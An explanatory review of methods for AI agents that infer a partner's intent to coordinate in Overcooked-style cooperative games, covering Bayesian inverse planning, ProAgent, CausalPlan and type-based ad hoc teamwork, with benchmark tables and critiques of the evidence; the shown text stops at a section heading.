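# Modelling teammate intent with language models to coordinate with unseen partners in cooperative games

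## Cooperating with an unfamiliar partner

In a cooperative game, all the players work for a shared score. People who play together regularly tend to do well partly because they know each other's habits. An artificial agent often lacks this advantage because it may have to play with a person or program that it has never encountered and cannot talk to. One recent approach uses a large language model, the kind of text-trained system behind chatbots. The agent gives the model a written description of the game and the partner's actions so far, uses the model to infer the partner's goal, and plans its own actions accordingly. Researchers have tested such agents mostly in simplified versions of Overcooked, a video game about cooking under time pressure.

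Suppose two cooks who cannot speak share a kitchen with one pot. The pot holds two onions and needs a third before the soup will cook. After that, somebody has to bring a dish, fill it and carry it to the serving counter. If one cook turns towards the dishes, the other should go for the onion. If both fetch dishes, the soup will still be uncooked when they reach the pot because nobody has added the third onion.

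*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes a very similar moment, with a second pot that already holds finished soup. The ideal plan has the human fetch the onion because they are better placed to do so, but they seem to be going for a dish. An agent that assumes an ideal partner expects the human to turn round, so it keeps walking towards its own dish dispenser.

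The agent needs to know its partner's intent, meaning the goal or task the partner is currently pursuing. It can't observe intent directly, so it has to infer it from the partner's behaviour. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the general ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others and predict their actions from them.

### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Computer scientists worked on this problem well before language models. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to build a single agent that could collaborate with previously unknown teammates on tasks to which all of them could contribute. They called this ad hoc teamwork. Their opening example is a bicycle accident in a foreign park, where several strangers without a common language rush to help and nobody knows who has a phone or has learned first aid.

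The designer of an ad hoc teammate controls only one member of the team. The others may be old programs that nobody can change any more, or robots from another laboratory, and the new agent has to work with them as they are. Stone and colleagues therefore propose a test that changes only one team member. The evaluator takes a team that can already do the task, replaces a random member with the candidate agent and records the team's score, then repeats this with a rival candidate in the same place. The better ad hoc teammate is the one whose teams score higher over many teams and tasks.

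Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied a stricter version of the problem, in which designers build their agents separately, with no chance to agree on a strategy, and the agents then meet and play once. According to Hu and colleagues, this differs from ad hoc teamwork in two ways. An ad hoc teammate usually learns about its partners as they interact, whereas a pure zero-shot agent has a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions) and no time to change it. A zero-shot agent also only has to coordinate with partners whose designers prepared them to meet strangers, while an ad hoc teammate must work with any partner.

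Later work on Overcooked uses the term "zero-shot coordination" more loosely. It usually means cooperating well from the first game, without prior agreement, with a partner the agent has neither trained nor played with. The partner may well be a person who has never heard of the problem, and the agent may revise its view of that person during the game. Agents that infer intent with a language model revise their view of a partner in this way. They fit the 2020 definition of ad hoc teamwork, although their designers tend to speak of zero-shot coordination.

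### The formal setting

At each time step t the game is in some state s. Each agent receives its own observation, which may reveal only part of the state, and its policy π picks an action on the basis of everything the agent has observed and done so far. The agents' actions together make up the joint action. The joint action and the current state determine the next state, possibly with an element of chance, and both agents receive the same reward r. The value of a pair of policies is the total reward the pair can expect:

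J(π₁, π₂) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Theorists call such a game a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In standard Overcooked, as *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) notes, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so partial observability matters less than it might seem. But neither cook can see the other's policy, or the task the other has in mind.

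Under this definition, a self-play score measures how well an agent does when paired with itself, so π₁ and π₂ come from the same training run. A cross-play score measures how well the agents do when π₁ and π₂ come from independent runs. If the self-play score is high and the cross-play score is low, the agents have probably learned a convention, an arbitrary way of acting or signalling that works only if both partners use it.

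Hu and colleagues illustrate the gap with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever and receive one point if they choose the same one. A pair that trains together will settle on one lever and score 1.0 every time, but players from separate training runs have no reason to settle on the same one, and choosing at random yields 0.1 on average. If matching on one of the levers earns only 0.9 points, self-play training never selects it, because the others score higher. For strangers it is the best choice, because it is the only lever that stands out and guessing among the other nine yields about 0.11.

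Their method, other-play, trains an agent with a copy of itself while randomly relabelling the game for each player, so the two cannot base private conventions on arbitrary labels. They tested it on Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and depend on hints. The maximum score is 25. An existing self-play method scored 23.97 when agents played with themselves and 2.52 in cross-play, where they played with agents from other training runs. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another run took it to mean "play your second". Adding other-play left the self-play score almost unchanged at 23.93 and raised the cross-play score to 15.32. The improvement is less complete with more players. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play for agents trained with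 a stronger version of other-play.

Hu and colleagues recommend cross-play as a convenient proxy for play with humans, but some of their own results give reason for caution. They tested a self-play agent that scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. With members of a board game club, it averaged 9.15, compared with 15.75 for their best other-play agent. Separate training runs of one algorithm can evidently develop shared conventions that people don't follow. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines the same question for zero-shot coordination algorithms and their implementation details.

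### Overcooked-AI

Carroll and colleagues built a research version of Overcooked, now known as Overcooked-AI, to make coordination difficult. The cooks put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, pour it into a dish and take it to the serving area, which earns the team 20 points. At every step each cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with the tile in front, for example to pick up an onion. A standard episode lasts 400 steps. Since one soup takes many moves, designers usually let language-model agents plan in skills, which are task-level behaviours that last several moves, such as "put an onion in the pot".

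The five standard layouts include Cramped Room, a small shared space where the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill pots and the other to deliver soup, so the team does better if each takes that role. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop where the cooks get in each other's way unless they move around it in compatible directions. Counter Circuit has a longer loop around a central counter. The efficient strategy there is to pass onions over the counter instead of carrying them around it, but players do not find this obvious.

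In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter separates the two cooks. One side has the onions and dishes, and the other has the pots and the serving area. The cooks cannot collide, but neither can deliver a soup alone, because one has to pass every onion and dish over the counter and the other has to pick it up and use it. A misunderstanding usually just slows the team down in other layouts, but here it can prevent the team from scoring at all, so results are often close to zero.

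Some experiments use Burrito, a variant in which the cooks follow a longer recipe (meat or mushroom, with rice and a tortilla) and also chop, grill and wash dishes.

### Agents that learned by playing

Language-model agents are usually compared with, and often paired with, agents whose policies come from training in the game itself. Most of these use reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise its reward. A handful recur in almost every study:

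- Self-play (SP) trains an agent only with a copy of itself.
- Population-based training (PBT) has a population of agents practise in pairs, and from time to time replaces the worst with copies of the best, with altered training settings.
- Fictitious co-play (FCP) first builds a pool of self-play agents, keeping half-trained versions along with finished ones, and then trains a final agent to play well with the whole pool.
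- Maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) also works in two stages, but rewards the members of the pool for behaving differently from one another.
- Cooperative open-ended learning (COLE) keeps adding partners during training and concentrates on those with which the agent still cooperates badly.
- Behaviour cloning (BC) uses no reward at all. It learns from recorded human games to predict which action a person would take.

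Researchers also use behaviour cloning as a convenient but rough substitute for human partners. Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recorded games per layout to learn from. Their cloned cooks sometimes got stuck repeating one useless action, so the researchers added a rule that makes a stuck cook act at random. On three layouts, most of the clones did about as well as an average human when paired with copies of themselves. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so scores with "human proxies" in those two layouts are rather weak evidence about humans.

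In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) paired all six kinds of agent with unseen AI partners. The table gives the mean team reward with the tested agent as the first cook, then as the second.

| Layout | SP | PBT | FCP | MEP | COLE | BC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 155 / 158 | 161 / 159 | 176 / 170 | 161 / 169 | 154 / 154 | 131 / 130 |
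| Coordination Ring | 104 / 128 | 119 / 128 | 136 / 138 | 152 / 140 | 150 / 144 | 96 / 96 |
| Counter Circuit | 30 / 36 | 44 / 35 | 43 / 38 | 54 / 65 | 85 / 86 | 48 / 40 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 151 / 190 | 148 / 136 | 141 / 170 | 116 / 178 | 188 / 150 | 150 / 83 |
| Forced Coordination | 13 / 29 | 21 / 61 | 56 / 19 | 24 / 35 | 40 / 41 | 40 / 21 |

No method is best in every layout. COLE is far ahead in Counter Circuit but mediocre in Cramped Room. In Forced Coordination, the ranking depends on which side of the counter the agent stands. PBT averages 21 points on one side and 61 on the other, while FCP shows the opposite pattern. Scores in this layout also vary widely between games (the 61 has a standard deviation of 42), so small differences in that row mean little. A self-play agent in the first position delivers less than one soup per game on average.

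### Why practice partners matter

Carroll and colleagues explain the weakness of self-trained agents by comparing competition with cooperation. In a competitive game, an agent can safely plan for a perfect opponent. In their small example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In a cooperative game, the same assumption backfires. The agent tries for 8 points, which requires the partner's best move, but the partner does something else and the team gets 1.

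Carroll and colleagues observed the same thing on a larger scale in the kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot. Human partners used both, so an agent would stand waiting for soup from the top pot while the human filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually expected traffic in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In a study with 60 human players, an agent trained with a model that imitated human play did significantly better overall than agents trained by self-play or population-based training, though by less than it had in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guess that the human players narrowed the gap by adapting to the other agents.

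A larger pool of practice partners helps only as far as it contains the right kind of variety. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* gives an example where this variety is missing, in a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. A human who dislikes onions fetches only tomatoes. The FCP agent has practised with many competent partners, but all of them made onion soup efficiently, so it ignores what the human is doing, adds onions to the tomatoes and ruins the order. The paper's remedy is to include partners with odd preferences in the pool, which requires someone to anticipate those preferences. Methods that rely on varied training partners also need training specific to the environment, so each new kitchen requires more preparation, as Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*.

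### Inferring intent with Bayes' rule

Instead of preparing for every kind of partner, an agent can try to work out what the present one is doing. The standard mathematical tool is Bayes' rule. For each goal the partner might have,

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

The first factor on the right is the prior, the probability the agent gave to the goal before watching. The second is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if the partner had that goal. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1, is the posterior, the agent's new belief about the partner's intent.

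Suppose that in the earlier kitchen with one pot, "fetch onion" and "fetch dish" each have a prior of 0.5. The partner takes a step towards the dishes. A cook who wants an onion would take that step with probability 0.1 (perhaps to get round an obstacle), and a cook who wants a dish would take it with probability 0.7. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.05 and 0.35, which add up to 0.40. Dividing by that sum gives a posterior of 0.125 for the onion and 0.875 for the dish. A second step towards the dishes raises "fetch dish" to 0.98. If the second step instead went towards the onions, with the two likelihoods swapped, both probabilities would return to 0.5.

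The numbers 0.1 and 0.7 have to come from somewhere. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, get them from a planner. For each possible goal the planner works out how good every action would be, and the model assumes that people choose better actions more often, without always choosing the best:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

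The parameter β represents how reliably the partner acts on the goal. When β is zero, the partner moves at random, so its steps reveal nothing about the goal. When β is very high, every step is treated as deliberate, so a single detour can nearly rule out the true goal. The procedure is called "inverse planning" because it reasons from actions to goals, the reverse of ordinary planning.

Baker and colleagues compared such models with human judgement. Sixteen people watched a dot move through simple mazes and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked goals. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a short cut to one goal. When the dot went round the wall anyway, people rated that goal less likely, much as the model did. The version of the model that best fitted people's ratings in this experiment allowed the dot to change its goal on the way. Allowing for such changes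 also matters with a kitchen partner, who may finish one task and start another at any moment.

In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied inverse planning to kitchens modelled on Overcooked; the journal version is Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021). Their agent keeps a probability for every way of assigning the cooks to the open tasks, including both cooks working on the same one. At each step it picks the most probable assignment and plans its own part. Two such agents finished a recipe in 35.3 steps on average, compared with 71.1 for two agents that each took the task they could finish fastest.

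An agent with the same prior as the full agent that never updated its beliefs took 37.6 steps, while one that updated from a uniform prior took 50.4. The prior, which assumed that cooks favour tasks they can finish quickly, therefore helped more on average than learning from the partner's behaviour. Updating mattered most where a recipe allowed several orders and neither cook could complete it alone. With new partners of other types, the full agent averaged 48.3 steps, slightly fewer than the 48.8 with the uniform prior and 50.0 without updating. However, its beliefs matched the judgements of 45 human observers better than the beliefs of any of the four alternatives did.

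Agents of this kind need somebody to list the possible goals, choose the prior and write a planner that can evaluate actions under each goal. Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *RECOLLAB*, argue that carefully designed state descriptions and likelihood models of this sort can be brittle when observations are incomplete or the environment is complicated. A language model might replace some of this manual work with general knowledge of tasks. It can connect a partner's walk towards the dishes with a soup that is nearly ready, without any practice games, and it can take its information about the kitchen in ordinary English. *LLM-Coordination* (2023), for instance, supplies the rules of Overcooked as text, with a short description of the layout that, for divided kitchens, includes where each cook stands and what each can reach. A new kitchen then requires a new description, whereas a reinforcement-learning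 agent would typically need retraining. ProAgent, which puts the partner's likely intent into words before planning, works this way. The game may not be entirely new to the model, though, since Overcooked is popular and the model's training text could easily include descriptions of how to play.

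## How a language model infers intent and plans at each decision

Several later kitchen agents build on ProAgent (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) or use it as a baseline. ProAgent ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model now several generations old, with no training in the kitchens. At each decision, the agent turns the state of the kitchen into text and asks the model for an analysis, a guess at the partner's intent and a skill. It then checks that the skill is possible and passes it to a path-finding program, which works out the moves. When the skill finishes, the agent queries the model again.

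The paper's appendix describes one such decision in Cramped Room, which has a single pot. ProAgent's cook holds an empty dish, the partner holds an onion, and the pot contains a finished soup.

### Turning the game into text

Overcooked-AI stores the kitchen as a grid of symbols for counters, dispensers, pots and cooks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues first asked MiniGPT-4, which accepts images, to plan directly from a picture of the grid, but it planned poorly. They then gave GPT-3.5 the grid of symbols, but it could not work out how far apart things were or choose individual moves.

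A translation step describes the scene in short sentences. For the soup scene, the text would be roughly "Player 0 holds one dish. Player 1 holds one onion. The soup in the pot is ready." The description can include coordinates, but the prompt includes instructions not to use them or plan movements.

The inverse-planning agents described earlier infer someone's goal from the direction they walk. ProAgent's language model can't do this because the sentences it receives leave out movement and mainly cover what the cooks are holding and what is in the pots. A partner walking empty-handed towards the dishes therefore looks much the same as one walking towards the onions. Until the partner picks something up, the model has to guess their goal from what the kitchen needs and what the partner did recently.

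More recent agents often use a stricter format. Zhang, Liang and colleagues, whose agent runs on a decision tree written by a language model, store each scene as a record with fixed fields. These are the object in each cook's hands, the number of onions in each pot, the state of the soup, the partner's last completed skill and the last skill the agent predicted for the partner. In Forced Coordination, the record also counts the onions, dishes and free spaces on the counters, because the cooks there can only pass things across the counters. This record contains no positions either.

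### The prompt and the reply

Before the scene description, the model receives a longer text that stays the same throughout the game. It explains that the two players share a score and cannot communicate, and that "a certain strategy" controls the partner. It then lists the available skills, which are picking up an onion, picking up a dish, putting an onion in a pot, filling a dish with soup, delivering soup and placing an object on a counter. Each skill has preconditions, written partly in simple code and partly in English.

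Some of the preconditions are advice on how to play well. In Overcooked, a cook can pick up a dish at any time, but the prompt permits this only when a soup is cooking or ready. ProAgent therefore relies partly on what the people who wrote its prompt knew about the game, as well as on the model's general knowledge.

The fixed text ends with example scenes and sample answers. In one scene, ProAgent's cook is holding an onion, the partner is holding nothing, and neither of the two pots is full. The sample answer contains an observation that both pots have room, a prediction that the partner will pick up an onion, and an instruction for ProAgent's cook to put its onion in a pot.

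The model's reply must follow the same pattern, with an analysis of the scene, then an intention for the partner, then a plan for its own cook. The intention must be one of the listed skills, so ProAgent's belief about its partner is a single label with no probability attached. The reply doesn't show whether the prediction was nearly certain or close to a coin toss. In the soup scene, the model predicted "put onion in pot" for the partner and chose "fill dish with soup" for its own cook. The two skills fit together because the partner can't add an onion until someone empties the pot.

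The order of the reply matters because a language model produces text piece by piece, each depending on the text before it. Asking for reasoning before the answer, known as chain-of-thought prompting, allows the guess about the partner to influence the plan but does not guarantee that it will. ProAgent has no step that calculates which skill would work best if the guess were right, or how much the team would lose if it were wrong.

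*Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DTPAgent, which uses one language model to predict the partner's next action from examples of what the partner did in earlier states, and another to predict the resulting state and reward. For each action it could take, the agent simulates several possible continuations, choosing its own later moves at random, then picks the action with the highest estimated value. Using models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, DTPAgent generally outscored both trained agents and earlier language-model agents when paired with unseen partners. More simulation improved its scores but requires more computation at every decision.

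### Checking the skill and carrying it out

GPT-3.5 sometimes chose skills that were impossible in the current scene, so ProAgent checks each skill before acting on it. "Fill dish with soup" requires a dish in hand and a soup that is cooking or ready. The soup scene met both conditions, but "pick up onion" would have failed the check because the cook's hands were full.

When a skill fails the check, a module called the Verificator sends the scene and the failed skill back to the model and prompts it to explain the problem step by step. The agent adds this explanation to the prompt and requests a new reply, repeating this until it gets a skill it can carry out. Each new reply also contains a new guess about the partner, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues regard as an indirect way of correcting beliefs. However, the agent makes the extra query because its own plan was impossible, so the query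 brings no new evidence about what the partner is doing.

The model can also make mistakes in the explanation. In one example, the cook is holding a dish and the proposed skill is to pick up an onion. The model marked the condition "my hand is not holding anything" as true, but found the error when prompted to double-check.

Once the agent has a legal skill, a conventional search program turns it into moves. In the soup scene, ProAgent's cook turns towards the pot at step 38, interacts with it at step 39 and is holding the soup by step 40. The same program finds a way round a partner who is blocking the path. Zhang, Yang and colleagues list these detours among ProAgent's cooperative behaviours, but taking them doesn't require the language model to understand the partner.

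### Memory and belief correction

ProAgent keeps a record of its recent decisions, including the scene, the analysis, the guess about the partner and the chosen skill. The record has a fixed length, so new entries replace the oldest. The next prompt can include the K most recent entries, with K set by the designer.

By then the agent can compare its earlier guess with what the partner actually did. Suppose that the partner in the soup scene gets tired of waiting and puts the onion down on a counter. ProAgent has two ways of correcting the record:

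- It can replace the guess, overwriting "put onion in pot" with "place object on counter". Later prompts then contain only what the partner did.
- It can annotate the guess, keeping "put onion in pot" but marking it as wrong. Later prompts then contain the mistake as well, which is meant to help the model work out why it misjudged the partner.

Replacing a false prediction in the prompt is simpler than annotating it, but deletes the evidence that the model misread this partner. Annotating it keeps that evidence but leaves the false prediction in the prompt, where a weak model might repeat it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe both options but don't compare their scores.

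Belief correction changes only the text in the model's next prompt. Its effect on the next guess depends entirely on how the model interprets the record, whereas Bayes' rule would lower the probability of a goal by a definite amount after an unexpected action. ProAgent also has no lasting description of its partner, because old entries drop out of the record. If the partner always leaves deliveries to somebody else, the model has to infer this again from the decisions that remain.

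### Scores with trained agents and human stand-ins

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested ProAgent with agents trained by self-play (SP), PBT, FCP, MEP and COLE. Their preprint reports ten episodes for each pairing, and they tested every pairing in both positions because the two cooks start in different places. The table compares ProAgent's mean reward with that of the best of these agents in the same position.

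| Layout | ProAgent as Player 0 | Best trained agent as Player 0 | ProAgent as Player 1 | Best trained agent as Player 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 197.3 | 196.3 (FCP) | 194.2 | 196.0 (FCP) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 228.7 | 201.3 (COLE) | 229.8 | 184.0 (MEP) |
| Coordination Ring | 175.3 | 168.8 (COLE) | 183.0 | 159.3 (MEP) |
| Forced Coordination | 49.7 | 44.7 (FCP) | 31.0 | 61.7 (PBT) |
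| Counter Circuit | 126.3 | 95.5 (COLE) | 128.5 | 100.8 (COLE) |

As Player 0, ProAgent had the highest score in all five layouts, but its one-point lead in Cramped Room is effectively a tie. It led most clearly in Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit, where it beat the best trained agent by about 27 to 46 points, or roughly one and a half to two extra soups per game.

The exception is Forced Coordination, where ProAgent averaged only 31.0 as Player 1, about half of PBT's 61.7. COLE (57.3), MEP (39.3) and FCP (32.2) also scored higher than ProAgent in the paper's table, though the text mentions only the loss to PBT. The trained partners there had fixed habits about where to hand things over, which ProAgent did not share. The scores also varied widely, with a reported spread of 33.9 for ProAgent, so its gaps to FCP and MEP may not be meaningful.

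The averages are also hard to compare because each agent's score is its mean with the five *other* agents, so a trained agent's average includes games with ProAgent, while ProAgent's does not. Stone and colleagues' test avoids this by testing each candidate with the same teammates.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues later ran ProAgent in the test behind the earlier table of trained agents' scores. ProAgent again clearly outscored the trained agents in Asymmetric Advantages, with 256.7 and 228.3 in the two positions, and in Counter Circuit, with 108.3 and 106.0. In Cramped Room it scored 171.0 and 168.3, slightly below FCP. It was roughly level with the best trained agents in Coordination Ring and as Player 0 in Forced Coordination, but well behind PBT as Player 1 in Forced Coordination. ProAgent's advantage over trained agents therefore seems real in the first two layouts and doubtful in the other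 three.

The original study also paired ProAgent with five behaviour-cloned stand-ins for human players. ProAgent beat the trained agents in four of the five layouts, and its average was more than 10% above COLE's. Switching positions made little difference to ProAgent, while several of the trained agents did much worse on one side than the other. One of its most striking wins was as Player 0 in Forced Coordination, a layout where behaviour-cloned players did much worse than people. No humans took part in the study, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues left ProAgent out of their own live games with people because it replies too slowly.

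### How much the guess about the partner helped

ProAgent has a sensible list of rules, a check for impossible skills and a competent path-finder, so it might score well even if it paid little attention to its partner. To test whether inferring intent helps, Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing parts of the system and measuring the effect. ProAgent scored 204 with both the analysis and the stated intent, 184 with the analysis but no intent, and 100 when the model chose a skill directly.

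Most of the improvement therefore came from analysing the scene before choosing a skill. Adding the stated intent raised the score by another 20 points, or one soup per game.

This is weak evidence that inferring intent helps. The test covers only Cramped Room, where one cook can do the whole job and the main problem is that the cooks get in each other's way. The paper reports no spread for any of the three scores. Each soup is worth 20 points, so averages of 204 and 184 correspond to 10.2 and 9.2 soups per game. Those averages could come from as few as five games in each condition, with totals of 51 and 46 soups.

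Removing the intent line may not stop the model from inferring its partner's intent. The analyses in the worked scenes also discuss what both cooks should do next, including that an empty-handed partner should pick up an onion. Unless the researchers rewrote those examples, the model probably still reasoned about its partner in the 184-point condition, so this reasoning could add more than 20 points. A more direct test would measure how often the model's guesses were right and whether correct guesses led to better decisions, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues reported only team scores.

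Without the Verificator, ProAgent's success rate over 100 steps dropped to 20%. The paper does not give the full agent's rate, so the size of the drop is unclear, but such a low rate suggests that GPT-3.5 needed a lot of help to choose workable skills. Inferring the partner's intent correctly is of little use if the agent then chooses an action it can't perform, such as picking up an onion while holding a dish.

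### CausalPlan

*CausalPlan* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness in choosing skills. It keeps most of ProAgent but replaces GPT-3.5 with smaller, openly available models, which were especially prone to choosing skills that made no sense in the current scene. It then adjusts the model's choice using scores learned from recorded games.

To obtain the scores, they had an agent trained with MEP play for 200,000 steps in the kitchen. They described each moment with a list of yes-or-no features, such as "the agent's hands are empty" or "pot 0 is empty", and labelled every movement with the most recent skill. They then trained a small neural network to predict the next skill from the current features and the agent's previous skill. During training, the network also estimated a weight between 0 and 1 for each link from a feature to a skill. In Cramped Room, for example, the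 link from "hands are empty" to "pick up onion" had a weight of 0.9. These weights form a table that the agent uses during play.

At each decision, the language model proposes several skills, each with a probability p_LLM. The causal score p_causal of a skill is the sum of the weights from all the features that are currently true. CausalPlan combines the two numbers:

p_final = γ × p_LLM + (1 − γ) × p_causal

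The parameter γ controls how much the agent relies on the language model. A softmax function converts the results into probabilities, and the agent picks a skill at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose the agent has just picked up an onion. The language model gives "place object on counter" a probability of 0.6 and "put onion in pot" a probability of 0.4. In the learned table, picking up an onion supports putting it in the pot with a weight of 0.6. If that is the only relevant link and γ is 0.5, the pot gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 and the counter gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. After softmax, the probabilities are about 0.55 for the pot and 0.45 for the counter, so the better skill is now more likely, but the agent would still choose the counter almost half the time.

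If none of the model's proposals is a valid skill, CausalPlan takes the skill with the highest causal score instead of prompting the model again.

The table below shows mean rewards as Player 1 with the five trained partners, for two of the four models that Nguyen and colleagues tested. The last column repeats ProAgent's original results with GPT-3.5.

| Layout | Qwen-14B | Qwen-14B + CausalPlan | Llama-70B | Llama-70B + CausalPlan | GPT-3.5 (original ProAgent) |
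| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 117.3 | 162.6 | 144.0 | 178.7 | 194.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 224.0 | 232.0 | 248.0 | 266.7 | 229.8 |
| Coordination Ring | 76.0 | 121.3 | 125.3 | 157.3 | 183.0 |
| Forced Coordination | 16.0 | 17.3 | 34.7 | 38.7 | 31.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 48.0 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 112.0 | 128.5 |

CausalPlan improved both models in every layout, although the gains in Forced Coordination were far smaller than the variation between runs. The two smallest models, Gemma-7B and Llama-8B, gained less on average. With Llama-70B, CausalPlan's average score across the two positions beat all five trained agents in three layouts. It was also the best agent in eight of ten tests with behaviour-cloned human stand-ins. However, the original ProAgent with GPT-3.5 scored higher in three of the five layouts.

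Part of CausalPlan's improvement comes from changes other than the causal scores. It splits ProAgent's single prompt in two and has a separate 35-billion-parameter model write the analysis. In Cramped Room with Llama-8B, this change alone raised the average from 110.7 to 121.3. Adding the causal scores raised it to 141.3, and adding the backup rule for invalid proposals raised it to 150.7. Nguyen and colleagues tuned γ only in layouts where CausalPlan had initially done badly, which may have slightly favoured CausalPlan.

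The source of the recorded games seems to matter a lot. When Nguyen and colleagues collected them with Llama-8B instead of the MEP agent, the full method averaged 125.3 in Cramped Room, barely more than the 121.3 with two prompts and no causal scores. Much of the benefit therefore appears to come from copying a well-trained agent's patterns of play. This weakens one of ProAgent's main advantages, that it needs no practice in the kitchen. MEP is also one of the five test partners, so the method uses games played by an agent it is later tested with.

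The word "causal" also needs caution. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their method can recover the true causes of an agent's choices, but the proof assumes that the recorded features include every relevant cause. Their features omit the cooks' positions, which very likely affect a trained agent's choice of skill. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned links, particularly those from the partner's state to the agent's own action, are hard to interpret.

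CausalPlan also does little to improve the inference of intent. It leaves the partner's previous actions out of the learned table because including them would make the links harder to learn, so the partner affects the scores only through features such as the object in its hands. The extra step also lengthened a 400-step game with Llama-70B from 40 minutes to about 68.

The later test by Zhang, Liang and colleagues included both ProAgent and a May 2026 revision of CausalPlan. CausalPlan scored higher in eight of the ten combinations of layout and position, but usually by only a few points. Its average across all ten was about 144, compared with about 142 for ProAgent. Because the two agents may have used different language models, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the causal scores.

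## Describing a partner as a type, a written hypothesis or a program

Some agents, unlike ProAgent, keep a lasting description of how their partner generally plays, called a partner model, so that they can plan around the partner's habits. A partner model can be a label from a fixed list of types, a sentence that a language model writes and revises, or a short program that imitates the partner.

| | Type | Written hypothesis | Program |
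| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What goes in | The partner's actions, or statistics about them, and records of earlier partners | A text record of the partner's actions | A record of each situation and what the partner did in it |
| What comes out | A label, often with a probability | A sentence about the partner's strategy, and a prediction | Code that gives an action for any situation |
| How the agent corrects it | It moves probability to another type | It scores the predictions and rewrites poor hypotheses | It gives more weight to programs that reproduce the partner's actions |
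| What it cannot express | A partner unlike any on the list, or differences within a type | Exact probabilities | Behaviour that no short set of rules captures |

### Choosing from a list of known types

*Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2017) describes PLASTIC, a standard method for ad hoc teamwork with types. The agent starts with a list of types, learned from earlier teammates or provided by an expert, and gives each one a probability. As it watches its new teammates, it raises the probability of the types that predict their actions well.

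PLASTIC comes in two versions. PLASTIC–Policy learns in advance a separate policy, called a best response, for playing with each known team. During the game, the agent follows the best response to whichever team currently seems most likely. PLASTIC–Model stores a predictor of each type's actions, and it plans during the game by simulating what might happen next. Each simulation draws a type at random according to the current probabilities, so the plan partly accounts for the agent's uncertainty.

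Plain Bayes' rule causes trouble here because the new partner is rarely an exact copy of an old one. If a type gives zero probability to something the partner does, Bayes' rule eliminates it permanently, even if it predicted everything else correctly. Barrett and colleagues therefore use a gentler update:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (1 − P(action | type)))

The parameter η is at most 0.5. Suppose two types each have a probability of 0.5, and the partner takes an action that has a probability of 0 under the first type and 0.25 under the second. With η at 0.5, the first type's weight falls to 0.25 and the second's to about 0.31. After rescaling, the first type still has a probability of 0.44. However, the agent takes longer to settle on the right type.

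Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC-Model in a game where four predators try to catch a prey on a grid. PLASTIC-Model controlled one predator, and programs students had written for a class assignment controlled the other three. It had four hand-written types, none of which matched the students' programs. Its teams still caught the prey 13.36 times in 500 steps on average, compared with 9.97 times when the fourth predator copied its teammates' behaviour. A list of types can evidently be useful without including the actual partner, as long as one of the types is similar enough.

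It isn't clear how often that condition holds in Overcooked. *CooT* (2025) reports an average return of 19.4 for PLASTIC in Coordination Ring and 38.3 for its own agent, a neural network that adapts directly to the recent interaction. *CooT* suggests that PLASTIC's list covered the test partners badly. That may be right, but the scores alone don't show that the list caused the gap, because the two agents differ in much more than the list.

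Types also omit differences between partners who share a label. Two cooks who both concentrate on plates might leave them on different counters, and an agent that has practised with only one of them may wait at the wrong counter. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) points out that most type-based methods ignore this variation when they train the best response.

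A partner may also change type during a game, although *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) notes that type-based methods typically assume a fixed type. The agent may have almost ruled out the new type by the time the partner changes. One remedy in the survey is to move the probability of each type gradually back towards its starting value, so that old evidence counts for less over time.

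### Asking a language model to pick the type

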